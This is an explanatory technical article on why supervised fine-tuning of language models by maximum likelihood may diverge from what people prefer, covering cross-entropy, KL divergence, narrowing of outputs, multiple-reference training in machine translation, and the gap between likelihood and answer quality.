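# The limits of supervised fine-tuning by maximum likelihood

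## What supervised fine-tuning optimises, and the case against it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on prompts paired with answers for it to imitate. It is usually an early step in turning the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers train by maximum likelihood, which means they adjust the model's parameters to make the answers in the training data as probable as possible. Since at least 2019, researchers have argued that this is the wrong target, or at best a rough stand-in for the right one. Someone who asks a question wants a good answer, which may not be the one in the data. The argument is partly mathematical and partly about language and human judgement.

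### From tokens to whole answers

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

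Multiplication turns these numbers into the probability of a longer stretch. The continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same rule covers whole answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model's probability for the answer is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

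where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that comes before token $t$. Any particular long answer is therefore improbable, even when each of its tokens is a likely one. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 1 chance in 38,000.

### Base models and what SFT adds

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. In a post on why chatbots need reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) observes that a base model given a question may produce the answer, a string of further questions, or a remark about how important the question is. All of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

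Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model so that it usually responds to a prompt by answering it. Developers collect prompts, pair each with one answer, and continue next-token training on these pairs. A person or a stronger model may have written the paired answer, which is called the reference answer.

SFT is now seldom the whole of what happens after pretraining. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, the early instruction-following models mostly relied on supervised training with curated examples, while recent ones increasingly combine it with two other kinds of training. Preference training uses records of which of two or more answers a judge found better. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. (The best-known method, reinforcement learning from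 human feedback or RLHF, is both at once, since its scores come from a model of human preferences.)

The usual order is SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. The open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 follow it, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes. Other recipes vary the order. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with SFT on about 9 million samples, goes through six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and tool use, and ends with RLHF. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes short SFT stages after and between runs of reinforcement learning to introduce particular abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work with checkable outcomes. An objection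 to SFT in 2026 is therefore mostly an objection to one stage among several, and it matters partly because of what the later stages inherit from SFT.

### The loss

Write $y^*$ for the reference answer to a prompt $x$. The cross-entropy loss on that pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

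The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. If the model gives the three tokens of a reference answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36, and the loss in natural logarithms is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. If training raises the 0.5 to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.43. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the training answers. The training program works out how the loss changes with each parameter, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole data set.

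In this formula, the text before each token, $y^*_{<t}$, comes from the reference and not from the model, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the reference is "The capital is Paris". When training reaches the last word, the model receives the prompt and "The capital is", and the loss depends on the probability it gives to "Paris" at that point. If the model would have begun with "Paris is" on its own, training on this pair does not cover what it would have written next.

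Teacher forcing makes SFT a form of what Zhao and colleagues call off-policy learning, in which a model learns from answers that come from another source. On-policy learning uses answers sampled from the current model. Zhao and colleagues also note in their survey that off-policy data has an advantage, because it can show a model behaviour that the model would not yet reliably produce by itself.

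### The loss as a distance between distributions

There is a second way to describe the same objective, and much of the technical debate uses it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero only when they agree. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of answers to $x$ in the training data. The forward KL from the data to the model averages over answers drawn from the data, and it takes two lines to connect it to the loss:

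$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

$$= -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \; - \; H(p)$$

The first term of the second line is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the data's answers to this prompt. The other term, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$, is the entropy of the data, which measures how spread out the answers are. Training cannot change the entropy because it does not contain $\theta$, so any step that lowers the average loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for both pretraining and SFT. Moving from pretraining to SFT therefore changes the data but not the kind of objective.

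If the data holds exactly one answer to a prompt, $p$ puts all its probability on that answer and $H(p)$ is zero. The loss then equals the forward KL, and both reach zero only if the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and averages over answers drawn from the model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

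The swap can change which of two models counts as closer to the target. For example, a prompt might have two good answers, A and B, and one bad answer, C. The target splits nearly all its probability evenly between A and B. A narrow model almost always gives A, while a broad model gives C 30% of the time and otherwise gives A and B equally often.

| | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
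|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The broad model is much closer to the target by forward KL, because the narrow one has nearly dropped B, but the narrow model is somewhat closer by reverse KL, because its outputs are nearly always good. In practice, forward KL requires only samples from the target, which a data set supplies. Reverse KL requires the target's probability for whatever the model happens to write, which a fixed list of reference answers doesn't include. Training methods that use reverse KL get that probability from another source. In on-policy distillation, as Huang and colleagues describe it, a teacher model scores the student's own answers.

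### The complaint of 2020

The objection to likelihood training came from work on summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that supervised models wrote natural and plausible summaries that were often untrue. The researchers checked 30 of the supervised model's summaries of Reddit posts and found 8 accurate. Training that model further on human preferences raised the count only to 11. A model that went straight from pretraining to preference training reached 26, though largely because it had learned to copy sentences from the post.

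A year later, some of the same researchers stated the objection in the form that others still repeat. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that maximising the likelihood of human-written text is misaligned with producing outputs that people judge to be good. They named three causes and supported the objection with an experiment in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on human comparisons to those from a supervised model ten times its size.

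Their first point is that the loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Diyi Yang's Stanford lecture *Post-training* (2026) gives an example in which the reference is "Avatar is a fantasy TV show" and the model is predicting the fourth token, "fantasy". Calling the show an adventure would be a small error, but calling it a musical would be plainly wrong. Suppose the model gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.6. The loss at that position is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to "adventure" or "musical", because the formula uses only the probability of the reference token.

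The next cause is poor demonstrations in the data. Maximum likelihood pushes a model to put probability on all the human demonstrations, including the poor ones, because the forward KL grows steeply when the model gives too little probability to anything the target contains. If a tenth of the answers in the data are careless, a model that matches the data perfectly will answer carelessly a tenth of the time. This was a practical concern for Stiennon and colleagues, whose reference summaries were written by Reddit users about their own posts. Their labellers gave only 23% of these summaries top marks for overall quality.

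The remaining cause is a shift between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token from the reference text before it, but in use it continues from its own output. If it makes an odd choice early on, it has to continue from text unlike what it saw in training. Its predictions may be worse there, which makes another odd choice more likely. The risk grows with length. With a 1% chance of an odd choice at each token, about 87% of 200-token answers will contain at least one. Stiennon and colleagues say only that the shift "can degrade performance", and they expected it to matter most for long outputs.

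Later papers repeat the list with changes. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), which studies notes of doctor-patient conversations, contrasts hallucinations with minor grammar errors. It also objects that the loss gives all labelled data the same weight, whatever its quality or difficulty. Its third item is also called distribution shift, but it refers to a different problem, in which new training data can wipe out what a model learned from the old.

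### The charge of narrowing

Another complaint, which is not on the 2020 list and became prominent later, is that SFT makes a model's output less varied than the base model's. *SED-SFT* (2026) attributes this to the loss itself, arguing that cross-entropy makes the model converge quickly on the single path given in the reference. The result is mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few answers when many others are as good. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes more of the loss of variety to small curated data sets, which lead a model to overfit their dominant patterns, and to the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) likewise finds that the narrowing depends on the training data as well as the method.

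The newer critics' complaint that likelihood training spreads probability over too few answers seems to conflict with an older one. Stiennon and colleagues complained that it spreads probability over too many, including bad demonstrations. The two criticisms can both be true, because the model has to cover every kind of answer in the data set, but the data usually contains only one answer for any single prompt.

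### The argument in premises

Put together, these complaints suggest a general argument that likelihood is the wrong thing to maximise:

1. A prompt usually has many correct answers.
2. The training data shows one of them, the reference answer.
3. The loss rewards only that one.
4. People's preferences rank answers by their quality, not by their likeness to a reference.

Therefore, training by maximum likelihood cannot capture what people prefer.

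The first premise covers two different situations. Goldberg is describing a single message that a writer can express in many ways. Yang is concerned with tasks that have no right answer, such as writing a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, where two good answers may share neither wording nor content. In both situations, a competent judge would accept more than one answer, and all the answers the judge would accept make up the correct-answer set.

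The second premise describes how developers normally build their data sets, but they could build them differently. The third is about the formula. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) offers a proof of a version of it: when a model scores a fixed list of candidates, a training step raises the score of the reference and lowers the score of every other candidate, including the valid ones. The fourth premise is about people, and the complaint about important and unimportant errors belongs under it.

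"Cannot capture" can be read in more than one way. The weaker reading is that the loss contains no information about which of two answers people would prefer, except what the choice of reference answers supplies. The stronger reading is that no amount of likelihood training, on any data, will produce a model whose answers people prefer. Critics do not always say which they mean, and the stronger claim needs much more support.

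Not everyone who doubts SFT relies on this argument. Goldberg describes its core claim, that training "punishes" a model for departing from the reference even when its own answer is equally valid, and calls it very intuitive but not very convincing, given how well supervised learning works in practice. He objects instead that demonstrations show a model what to say but never give it a signal that something it said was wrong. He also argues that a reference answer to a factual question may contain information the model lacks. Training on such pairs, if the lesson generalises at all, teaches the model to make things up, which would be a problem even if every question had exactly one correct answer.

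## What training on one reference does to the other correct answers

The argument's first premise, that a prompt usually has many correct answers, is the easiest to support. Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues, in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2020), cite earlier work by Dreyer and Marcu, which found that naturally occurring sentences have billions of valid translations. Joshi, Li and colleagues observe in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) that changing the method, wording or even punctuation of a mathematics olympiad proof produces another text that deserves full marks.

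The premise holds less often for single tokens. *SED-SFT*, which examined solutions to mathematical problems, found that fixed connectives, structural symbols and specific terms have few alternatives, and that models predict them with above-average confidence. For example, only one continuation is correct after "the area is 5 × 3 =". The third premise, that the loss rewards only the reference, therefore matters most where a solution could continue in several ways.

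### The push on each option

A language model first computes a number for each option, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If option $j$ has logit $z_j$, its probability is

$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Write $r$ for the reference option. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_r = -z_r + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_j$ is $e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just $\pi_j$. The term $-z_r$ contributes $-1$, and only for the reference. Therefore

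$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_r} = \pi_r - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \pi_j \quad \text{for } j \neq r$$

Gradient descent raises the reference's logit in proportion to one minus its current probability. It lowers every other logit in proportion to that option's current probability, whether or not the option is correct.

Suppose a prompt has three correct answers, A, B and C, and one wrong answer, W. The training data gives B as the reference. One step of size 1 on the logits has this effect:

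| Answer | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.28 |
| B (correct, reference) | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.56 |
| C (correct) | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.08 |
| W (wrong) | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.08 |

The step pushes A down five times as hard as W, only because the model had given A five times the probability. Afterwards, A is about 3.4 times as likely as W. The total probability of a correct answer rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92, but the combined probability of A and C, the correct answers not used as the reference, falls from 0.60 to 0.36. Two more steps of the same size would raise B to 0.78 and reduce A and C to a combined 0.17.

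Even the small gain in correctness depends on the starting point. Suppose a model gives A 0.90, B 0.05 and W 0.05, and we train it on B in the same way. A falls to 0.67, B rises to 0.24 and W rises to 0.09. W gains probability because the step lowers its logit much less than A's. The total probability of a correct answer drops from 0.95 to 0.91. A single step on a correct answer can therefore make a model less accurate if it was already confident in a different correct answer, although further training on B would eventually bring W's probability close to zero.

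In a real model the options at each position are tokens, so the example applies most directly at the token where correct answers diverge. When the reference is "The capital is Paris", training lowers the probability of "Paris" as the first word but, because of teacher forcing, does not directly change the probabilities of the words that would have followed it. An answer that begins with "Paris" may be as well formed as before, but the model is less likely to produce it.

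### Rewarding the whole correct-answer set

For comparison, consider a loss that has no favourite among the correct answers. Let $S$ be the correct-answer set and $\rho$ the total probability that the model gives it, here A + B + C. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_S = -\log \rho = -\log \sum_{i \in S} e^{z_i} + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The last term again contributes $\pi_j$ to every gradient. For a correct answer, the other term contributes $-\pi_j/\rho$, so

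$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_S}{\partial z_j} = -\pi_j \, \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \quad \text{for } j \in S, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_S}{\partial z_j} = \pi_j \quad \text{for } j \notin S$$

In the four-answer example, $\rho$ is 0.9. The gradients are about −0.056 for A, −0.033 for B, −0.011 for C and +0.1 for W, so a training step raises the logits of all three correct answers and lowers only W's.

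This loss still doesn't create variety, because it depends only on the total probability of the correct answers. It is 0.105 whether A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, have 0.3 each, or A has 0.9 and the others have 0. Each gradient step also raises a correct answer's logit in proportion to the probability that answer already has. Starting from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, one step of size 1 raises A to 0.513 and B to 0.301, but C falls to 0.098 even though its logit rises, because A's logit rises more.

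Huang and colleagues show why the split between correct answers stays roughly the same. If we remove the wrong answers from the model's distribution and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, $\rho$, each correct answer becomes $1/\rho$ times as probable as in the model. The forward KL from this trimmed distribution to the model is then $-\log \rho$, so training on the whole set of correct answers amounts to imitating the model's own correct answers in their existing proportions. Huang and colleagues also prove that an ideal update, which balances a higher success rate against distance from the current model, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Neither result gives us reason to expect training to restore C if the model has nearly dropped it.

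The set loss also requires a way to tell which answers belong to the set. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an objective of this kind, which suits problems whose solutions can be checked. An ordinary SFT data set doesn't include information about which other answers are correct, and nobody could list every good answer to a request for an essay or advice.

### What maximum likelihood does with many references

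There is a serious objection to the third premise. The calculation with B as the reference describes one training step on one pair, whereas maximum likelihood is a rule for a whole data set. Suppose many people answer the same prompt, and a share $p_j$ of them gives answer $j$. Averaged over their references, the gradient on each logit is

$$\sum_r p_r \left( \pi_j - \mathbf{1}[j = r] \right) = \pi_j - p_j$$

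where $\mathbf{1}[j=r]$ is 1 for the reference and 0 otherwise. The push is zero when the model gives each answer the same share that people do.

The earlier model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and C and W 0.1 each. If ten people write references, and five write A, three write B and two write C, the average gradient is zero for A and B, −0.1 for C and +0.1 for W. Training therefore leaves A and B unchanged on average and moves probability from the wrong answer, W, to the underweighted correct answer, C. Individual steps on B still lower A's probability, but the steps on A raise it again.

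With enough references sampled from people, then, maximum likelihood recovers the distribution of their answers, provided the model can represent several valid answers at once. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of robot controller that cannot, because it predicts a single bell curve over joint positions. If the arm can reach an object in two ways, the best fit is centred on the average of the two, which may not reach the object at all. A language model can give both A and B a high probability, because a softmax assigns probability to separate options without having to favour anything between them.

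The argument that fine-tuning narrows a model's answers rests on the sample optimum. When a prompt has a single reference, the loss is lowest if the model gives that reference a probability of 1. This optimum also requires that nothing limits which distributions the model can represent, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). The population optimum is instead the distribution that people would produce if enough of them answered each prompt. *SED-SFT* describes the pull towards the sample optimum when it says that cross-entropy drives a model onto the single path in the reference.

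The sample optimum also applies only to prompts in the training data. Joshi and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood for a model that can represent any distribution over the answers that a candidate rule for correctness accepts. On a training prompt, the model copies the proportions in the data. On a new prompt, the likelihood doesn't determine which of the equally well-fitting rules the model follows, or which of the answers allowed by that rule it gives. Most of what users type is new, so what happens to A and C in practice depends on how the model generalises from one prompt to another, which has to be tested by experiment.

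### Translation with one reference per sentence

Machine translation has a long record on this question because researchers trained models for years on one reference per sentence, knowing that a sentence can have many correct translations. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) asked whether models trained this way with cross-entropy could still learn the spread of valid translations. Their largest data set had 35.5 million English–French sentence pairs.

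The sentence "(The President cut off the speaker)" appears almost 800 times in the English–French data, with 36 different translations, so the model's probabilities for those translations can be compared directly with their frequencies in the data. The two matched closely, as they would at the population optimum.

They also tested individual words by replacing every occurrence of ten words in the training data with one of two stand-ins, in fixed proportions, and training a new model. Translations drawn at random from this model used the stand-ins in about the same proportions. Beam search, which keeps a short list of the most probable partial translations and was the usual way to produce output, exaggerated whichever stand-in was more common. At least some of the narrowness people saw in translation systems therefore came from beam search rather than training.

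The models' translations varied more than people's did, which is the opposite of collapse. Ott and colleagues had ten people translate each of 500 test sentences, and measured overlap with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases two texts share. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French had an expected BLEU of 44.5 with each other, compared with 28.6 for two random samples from the model. For German, the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. Much of the models' extra variety was bad. The average sample scored 39.1 against its closest human translation, while the top five translations from beam search averaged 65.7.

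Ott and colleagues did not establish why the models spread probability so widely, but they suspected it was because neural networks compute smooth functions, which cannot easily give one sentence a high probability without giving some to similar sentences. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training targets were mostly copies of the source sentence, because of careless data collection. In experiments with artificial copies, a model trained on data with a small share of copies produced exact copies less often than they appeared in the data. It made up the difference with partial copies, which were not in the data.

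These results are strong evidence against the claim that one reference per prompt must lead to one answer per prompt. They are weaker evidence about SFT, which starts from a pretrained model and usually involves far less data. Still, they suggest that similarity between training examples softens the effect. A large corpus contains many similar sentences that different people translated differently, and the model can hardly fit each one in isolation because it uses the same parameters for all of them. What it learns from one reference carries over to similar sentences, and the effects of conflicting references partly cancel.

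If this explanation is right, extra references should help most when data is scarce, which is what Khayrallah and colleagues found. They used a paraphrasing model in place of the missing references. At each word, the paraphraser gave a probability to every possible next word, and they trained the translation model to match that distribution. They sampled a new paraphrase on each pass. Half of the training used the ordinary loss on the original reference. On twelve data sets of about 8,000 to 47,000 lines, BLEU rose by 1.2 to 7.0 points.

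For one language pair, Bengali to English, the gain varied with the amount of data. It was 2.7 points with 15,000 lines, 3.7 with 25,000, 1.6 with 50,000 and 0.8 with 100,000. With the full 132,000 it was 0.1, which was not statistically significant.

Some of the benefit may have come from the knowledge of English that the paraphraser passed on to the small translation models, since it had learned from a data set built on more than 50 million lines of text. Khayrallah and colleagues also tried replacing the reference with one fixed paraphrase, which raised the Indonesian score from 5.3 to 8.8. Sampling a fresh paraphrase each time raised it to 11.6. Both methods used the same paraphraser, so the additional 2.8 points probably came from the variety of paraphrases.

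### Adding real references

Translation researchers also tested the more obvious remedy of paying for several human answers per prompt, so that the second premise no longer holds.

Zheng, Ma and Huang believed their 2018 paper, *Multi-Reference Training with Pseudo-References for Neural Translation and Text Generation*, was the first to train a translation system on multiple references. In a set-up resembling modern SFT, they trained a model on a million Chinese–English pairs with one reference each, then continued training on 4,667 sentences with four human translations each. The model scored 33.6 BLEU on the test set after the first stage, 34.5 when the second stage used only the first of the four translations, and 35.2 when it used all four.

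Zheng and colleagues then generated more references by aligning words of similar meaning in the human translations and recombining the pieces. Three translations of a sentence about Indonesia's opposition to foreign troops yielded 213 combinations. Training with 50 references per sentence, most of them generated, reached a BLEU score of 36.0. Human references made a bigger difference for image captions, perhaps because people vary more in how they describe a picture than in how they translate a sentence. Going from one human caption per picture to five raised BLEU from 26.7 to 30.9.

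Additional references help only if they are correct answers to the same prompt. Wu, Wieting and Smith (2024), in *Learning from Many Voices*, fine-tuned models on literary works in which each source paragraph had at least two published English translations. They grouped the paragraphs by how similar in meaning the translations were, and kept the number of training pairs equal. For one model on French, training on the low-similarity group gave 19.5 BLEU, the medium group 34.7 and the high group 35.0. Professional translators preferred the high-similarity model's output in 76% of comparisons and the low-similarity model's in 11%.

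Low similarity between two translations of a paragraph can mean that the translators read it very differently, or that someone matched the wrong passages. Maximum likelihood training will reproduce either kind of variation, though only some of it is useful. Wu and colleagues also found that sets of human translations worked better than sets filled out with machine-written ones, and that the mixed sets sometimes did worse than a single human reference.

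BLEU measures closeness to references, so these gains are in accuracy. Neither experiment with several human references tested whether the trained model's own outputs became more varied, though the gradient gives good reason to expect that they did.

### When SFT approaches the sample optimum

SFT differs from large-scale translation training in ways that mostly push the model towards the sample optimum. One difference is repetition. Suppose a data set contains 100 requests for a thank-you note, where 60 references begin "Thank you" and 40 begin "I wanted to", and nothing in the requests predicts which. Early in training, the model does best by giving the two openings probabilities of 60% and 40%, for an average loss of 0.67 on that choice. But a large model that sees the requests several times can use accidental details, such as the recipient's name, to memorise which opening goes with each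 request, and so bring its training loss on that choice close to zero.

This habit raises the model's loss on new requests. If the model now begins with "Thank you" 95% of the time, while the references still split 60 to 40, its average loss is 1.23. A developer who watches the loss on held-out examples and stops training when it begins to rise will keep much of the variety. A developer who picks the final model by its score on a benchmark with one right answer per question may not notice that variety has been lost.

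Fine-tuning also tends to stop well before the training loss reaches its minimum. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes this to the limited number of updates in SFT and the noise of training, though it makes the point about an altered version of the loss. Training therefore moves a model towards the point mass but usually doesn't reach it. How far the model moves depends on the size of the data set, the number of passes over it and the step size.

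Using a teacher model's answers as references raises a separate problem that more of its answers cannot fix, because the student is trained to match the teacher's distribution. If people would split evenly between A and B but the teacher writes A 95% of the time, more samples will bring the student closer to 95%. Adding a second teacher helps only to the extent that its biases differ from the first's, and two language models often share many biases.

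Shared parameters kept the translation models broad, but they can also spread a narrow pattern to questions outside the training data. Dierking and colleagues trained three language models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered two reasonable actions that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and in any one training run the target answer always came from the same side. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all of the held-out questions. The shift was similarly strong for questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

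This did not require memorisation. The references all agreed, so no opposing examples cancelled their effect, and the models generalised what they had learned to prompts they had never seen. Dierking and colleagues built this data to be one-sided, and ordinary SFT data is more mixed. But answers that all follow one style guide, or all come from one model, may be quite one-sided in the respects that the guide or model controls. With such data, training for only a single pass or using many prompts offers little protection.

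### Whether it matters that the other answers disappear

Joshi and colleagues take roughly the position that even if SFT narrows a model, this may not harm anyone. In their view, the purpose of SFT is to train a model to produce one good answer, so the model doesn't need to match the proportions in which demonstrators give their answers. In their extreme example, every answer to every question is correct. A learner would then always be right without training, but no amount of data would let it reproduce a particular demonstrator's preferences across an unlimited range of questions.

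This argument supports narrowing but gives little support to maximum likelihood, which on this view is a harder objective than necessary. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood is as efficient as any method when the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a small known family. Maximum likelihood can fail when only the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small family.

Suppose a learner must choose between two rules for which answers are correct, then spread its answers evenly over the set that rule accepts. The true rule accepts $y_0$ and 100 others, the false rule accepts $y_0$ and 99 different others, and the demonstrator always gives $y_0$. Maximum likelihood selects the false rule, because its smaller set gives $y_0$ a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101. The resulting model is right only when it answers $y_0$, which is 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it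 sees.

A language model doesn't have to spread probability evenly across answers, and could learn to say $y_0$. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't predict how SFT will usually turn out. Joshi and colleagues also construct a learner that succeeds with the same single references. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule, discards any rule that rejects a demonstration, and doubles the weight of any rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer. With 1,000 candidate rules, it makes at most nine mistakes if the demonstrations are always correct. This isn't a practical way to train a neural network, which can express too many rules to keep a weight for each. But it shows that one reference per prompt can contain enough information to learn which answers are correct, even though the cross-entropy loss treats every other answer alike.

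The other answers become valuable when it is unclear which one is right. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies learners that may return several answers and succeed if the best of them is good. Suppose a question has two possible answers, only one of them correct, and demonstrators choose the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that may give only one answer has to work out which answer the demonstrators choose more often, and it needs on the order of 10,000 examples to come within one percentage point of their accuracy. A learner that may give two answers can return both and needs no examples. In general, allowing a second answer reduces the number of examples needed in the worst case from the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall relative to the demonstrators.

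In the four-answer example, A and B were both known to be correct, so a model that drops A loses variety but not accuracy, however many times someone samples from it. If the data's author had only guessed that B was better, dropping A could remove the model's only correct answer.

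## Why likelihood is not a measure of quality

The fourth premise of the argument is that people rank answers by quality, not by similarity to a reference. Few people dispute this, but critics have to show that likelihood and quality rank answers differently often enough to matter.

Researchers use likelihood as a score in two ways, and both can mislead. They judge a model by the probability it gives to reference answers, which the training loss measures. They also judge an answer by the probability a model gives it, for example when a program picks the most probable answer to show a user.

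### Two models with the same loss

Suppose someone asks when a meeting is, and the reference answer is "The meeting is on Tuesday". An accurate model assigns a probability of 0.5 to this sentence and 0.5 to "It's on Tuesday". An unreliable model assigns 0.5 to the reference and 0.5 to "The meeting is on Thursday". The loss depends only on the probability of the reference, so both models have a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.693, even though the first is always right and the second is right only half the time.

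The loss can even be lower for the worse model. If the accurate model shifts to 0.4 on the reference and 0.6 on the paraphrase, it is still always right, but its loss rises to 0.92. If the unreliable model shifts to 0.6 on the reference and 0.4 on the wrong day, its loss falls to 0.51, although it is still wrong 40% of the time. A training step also treats the paraphrase and the wrong day by the same rule, because the push on each alternative depends only on its current probability.

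More reference answers would distinguish between the two models. If half the people who answer this question write "It's on Tuesday", the unreliable model's average loss is infinite, because it assigns that sentence zero probability.

### Facts are a small share of the tokens

In a longer answer, the day is one token among many, and the loss is the sum of every token's loss. Suppose a model answers in 20 tokens, one of which names the day. It gives the correct day a probability of 0.95 and each of the other 19 tokens 0.80. Further training then raises the probability of those 19 to 0.85 but lowers the correct day's to 0.40. The loss on the wording drops by 1.15 and the loss on the day rises by 0.87, so the total is lower even though the model now gets the day wrong more often than not.

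That case is extreme, and there is also an opposite tendency, because facts are often hard to guess and so can account for more of the loss than their number suggests. A model with no idea which day is correct gives each a probability of 1/7, for a loss of 1.95, as much as nearly nine wording tokens predicted with probability 0.80. Learning facts is therefore one good way to lower the loss. But the choice between two synonyms stays unpredictable however good the model is, and the loss gives both kinds of uncertainty the same weight. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (Nguyen, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that describes its shop as open at the weekend but closed on Saturday, a contradiction that involves only a word or two.

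Researchers evaluating a language model usually report its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes checking this number by comparing the model's perplexity on two closely matched prompts and calculating how much of the difference comes from the few tokens that ought to matter.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging the loss can hide an error almost completely when a model copies a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers transformers, the standard design for language models, with the common ways of encoding position. If such a model copies some pattern correctly and with near certainty at every length, it must copy some other long strings wrongly with an average loss close to zero.

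A model can copy a string incorrectly and still have a low average loss. One test used a string of zeros and a string of zeros ending in a single 1. In a long string, one changed digit hardly affects the model's predictions, so it writes a final 0 in both cases. If it gives the correct 1 a probability of 0.001, the loss at that position is 6.9, but this adds only 0.007 to the average over 1,000 tokens. A small model trained to copy and Google's Gemma 3 4B both followed the predicted pattern, though Gemma's results were noisy.

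Veličković and colleagues also show that a model can score badly because it is overconfident. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is 0.93. A model that always gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so a developer who picks the model with the lower loss will pick the one that is guessing. That might make sense if users rely on the stated probabilities, but not if they only see the answer.

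### Poor demonstrations

A model that fits its data perfectly repeats the bad demonstrations as often as they occur, so the average quality of its answers equals the average quality of the demonstrations. There is therefore no reason to expect likelihood training alone to make a model better than its demonstrators on average.

Developers can sometimes get around this by lowering the temperature when they generate text, which makes probable answers even more probable. A temperature of 0.5, applied to whole answers, squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a prompt has one good answer at 0.9 and one bad answer at 0.1, the bad answer's share falls to about 1%. But suppose there are 90 good answers at 0.01 each, and the bad one is a stock phrase at 0.1. Squaring then raises the bad answer's share to 53%, and a program that always picks the most probable answer will pick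 the bad one every time. Low temperature favours common answers, so it helps only if good answers resemble each other more than bad ones do.

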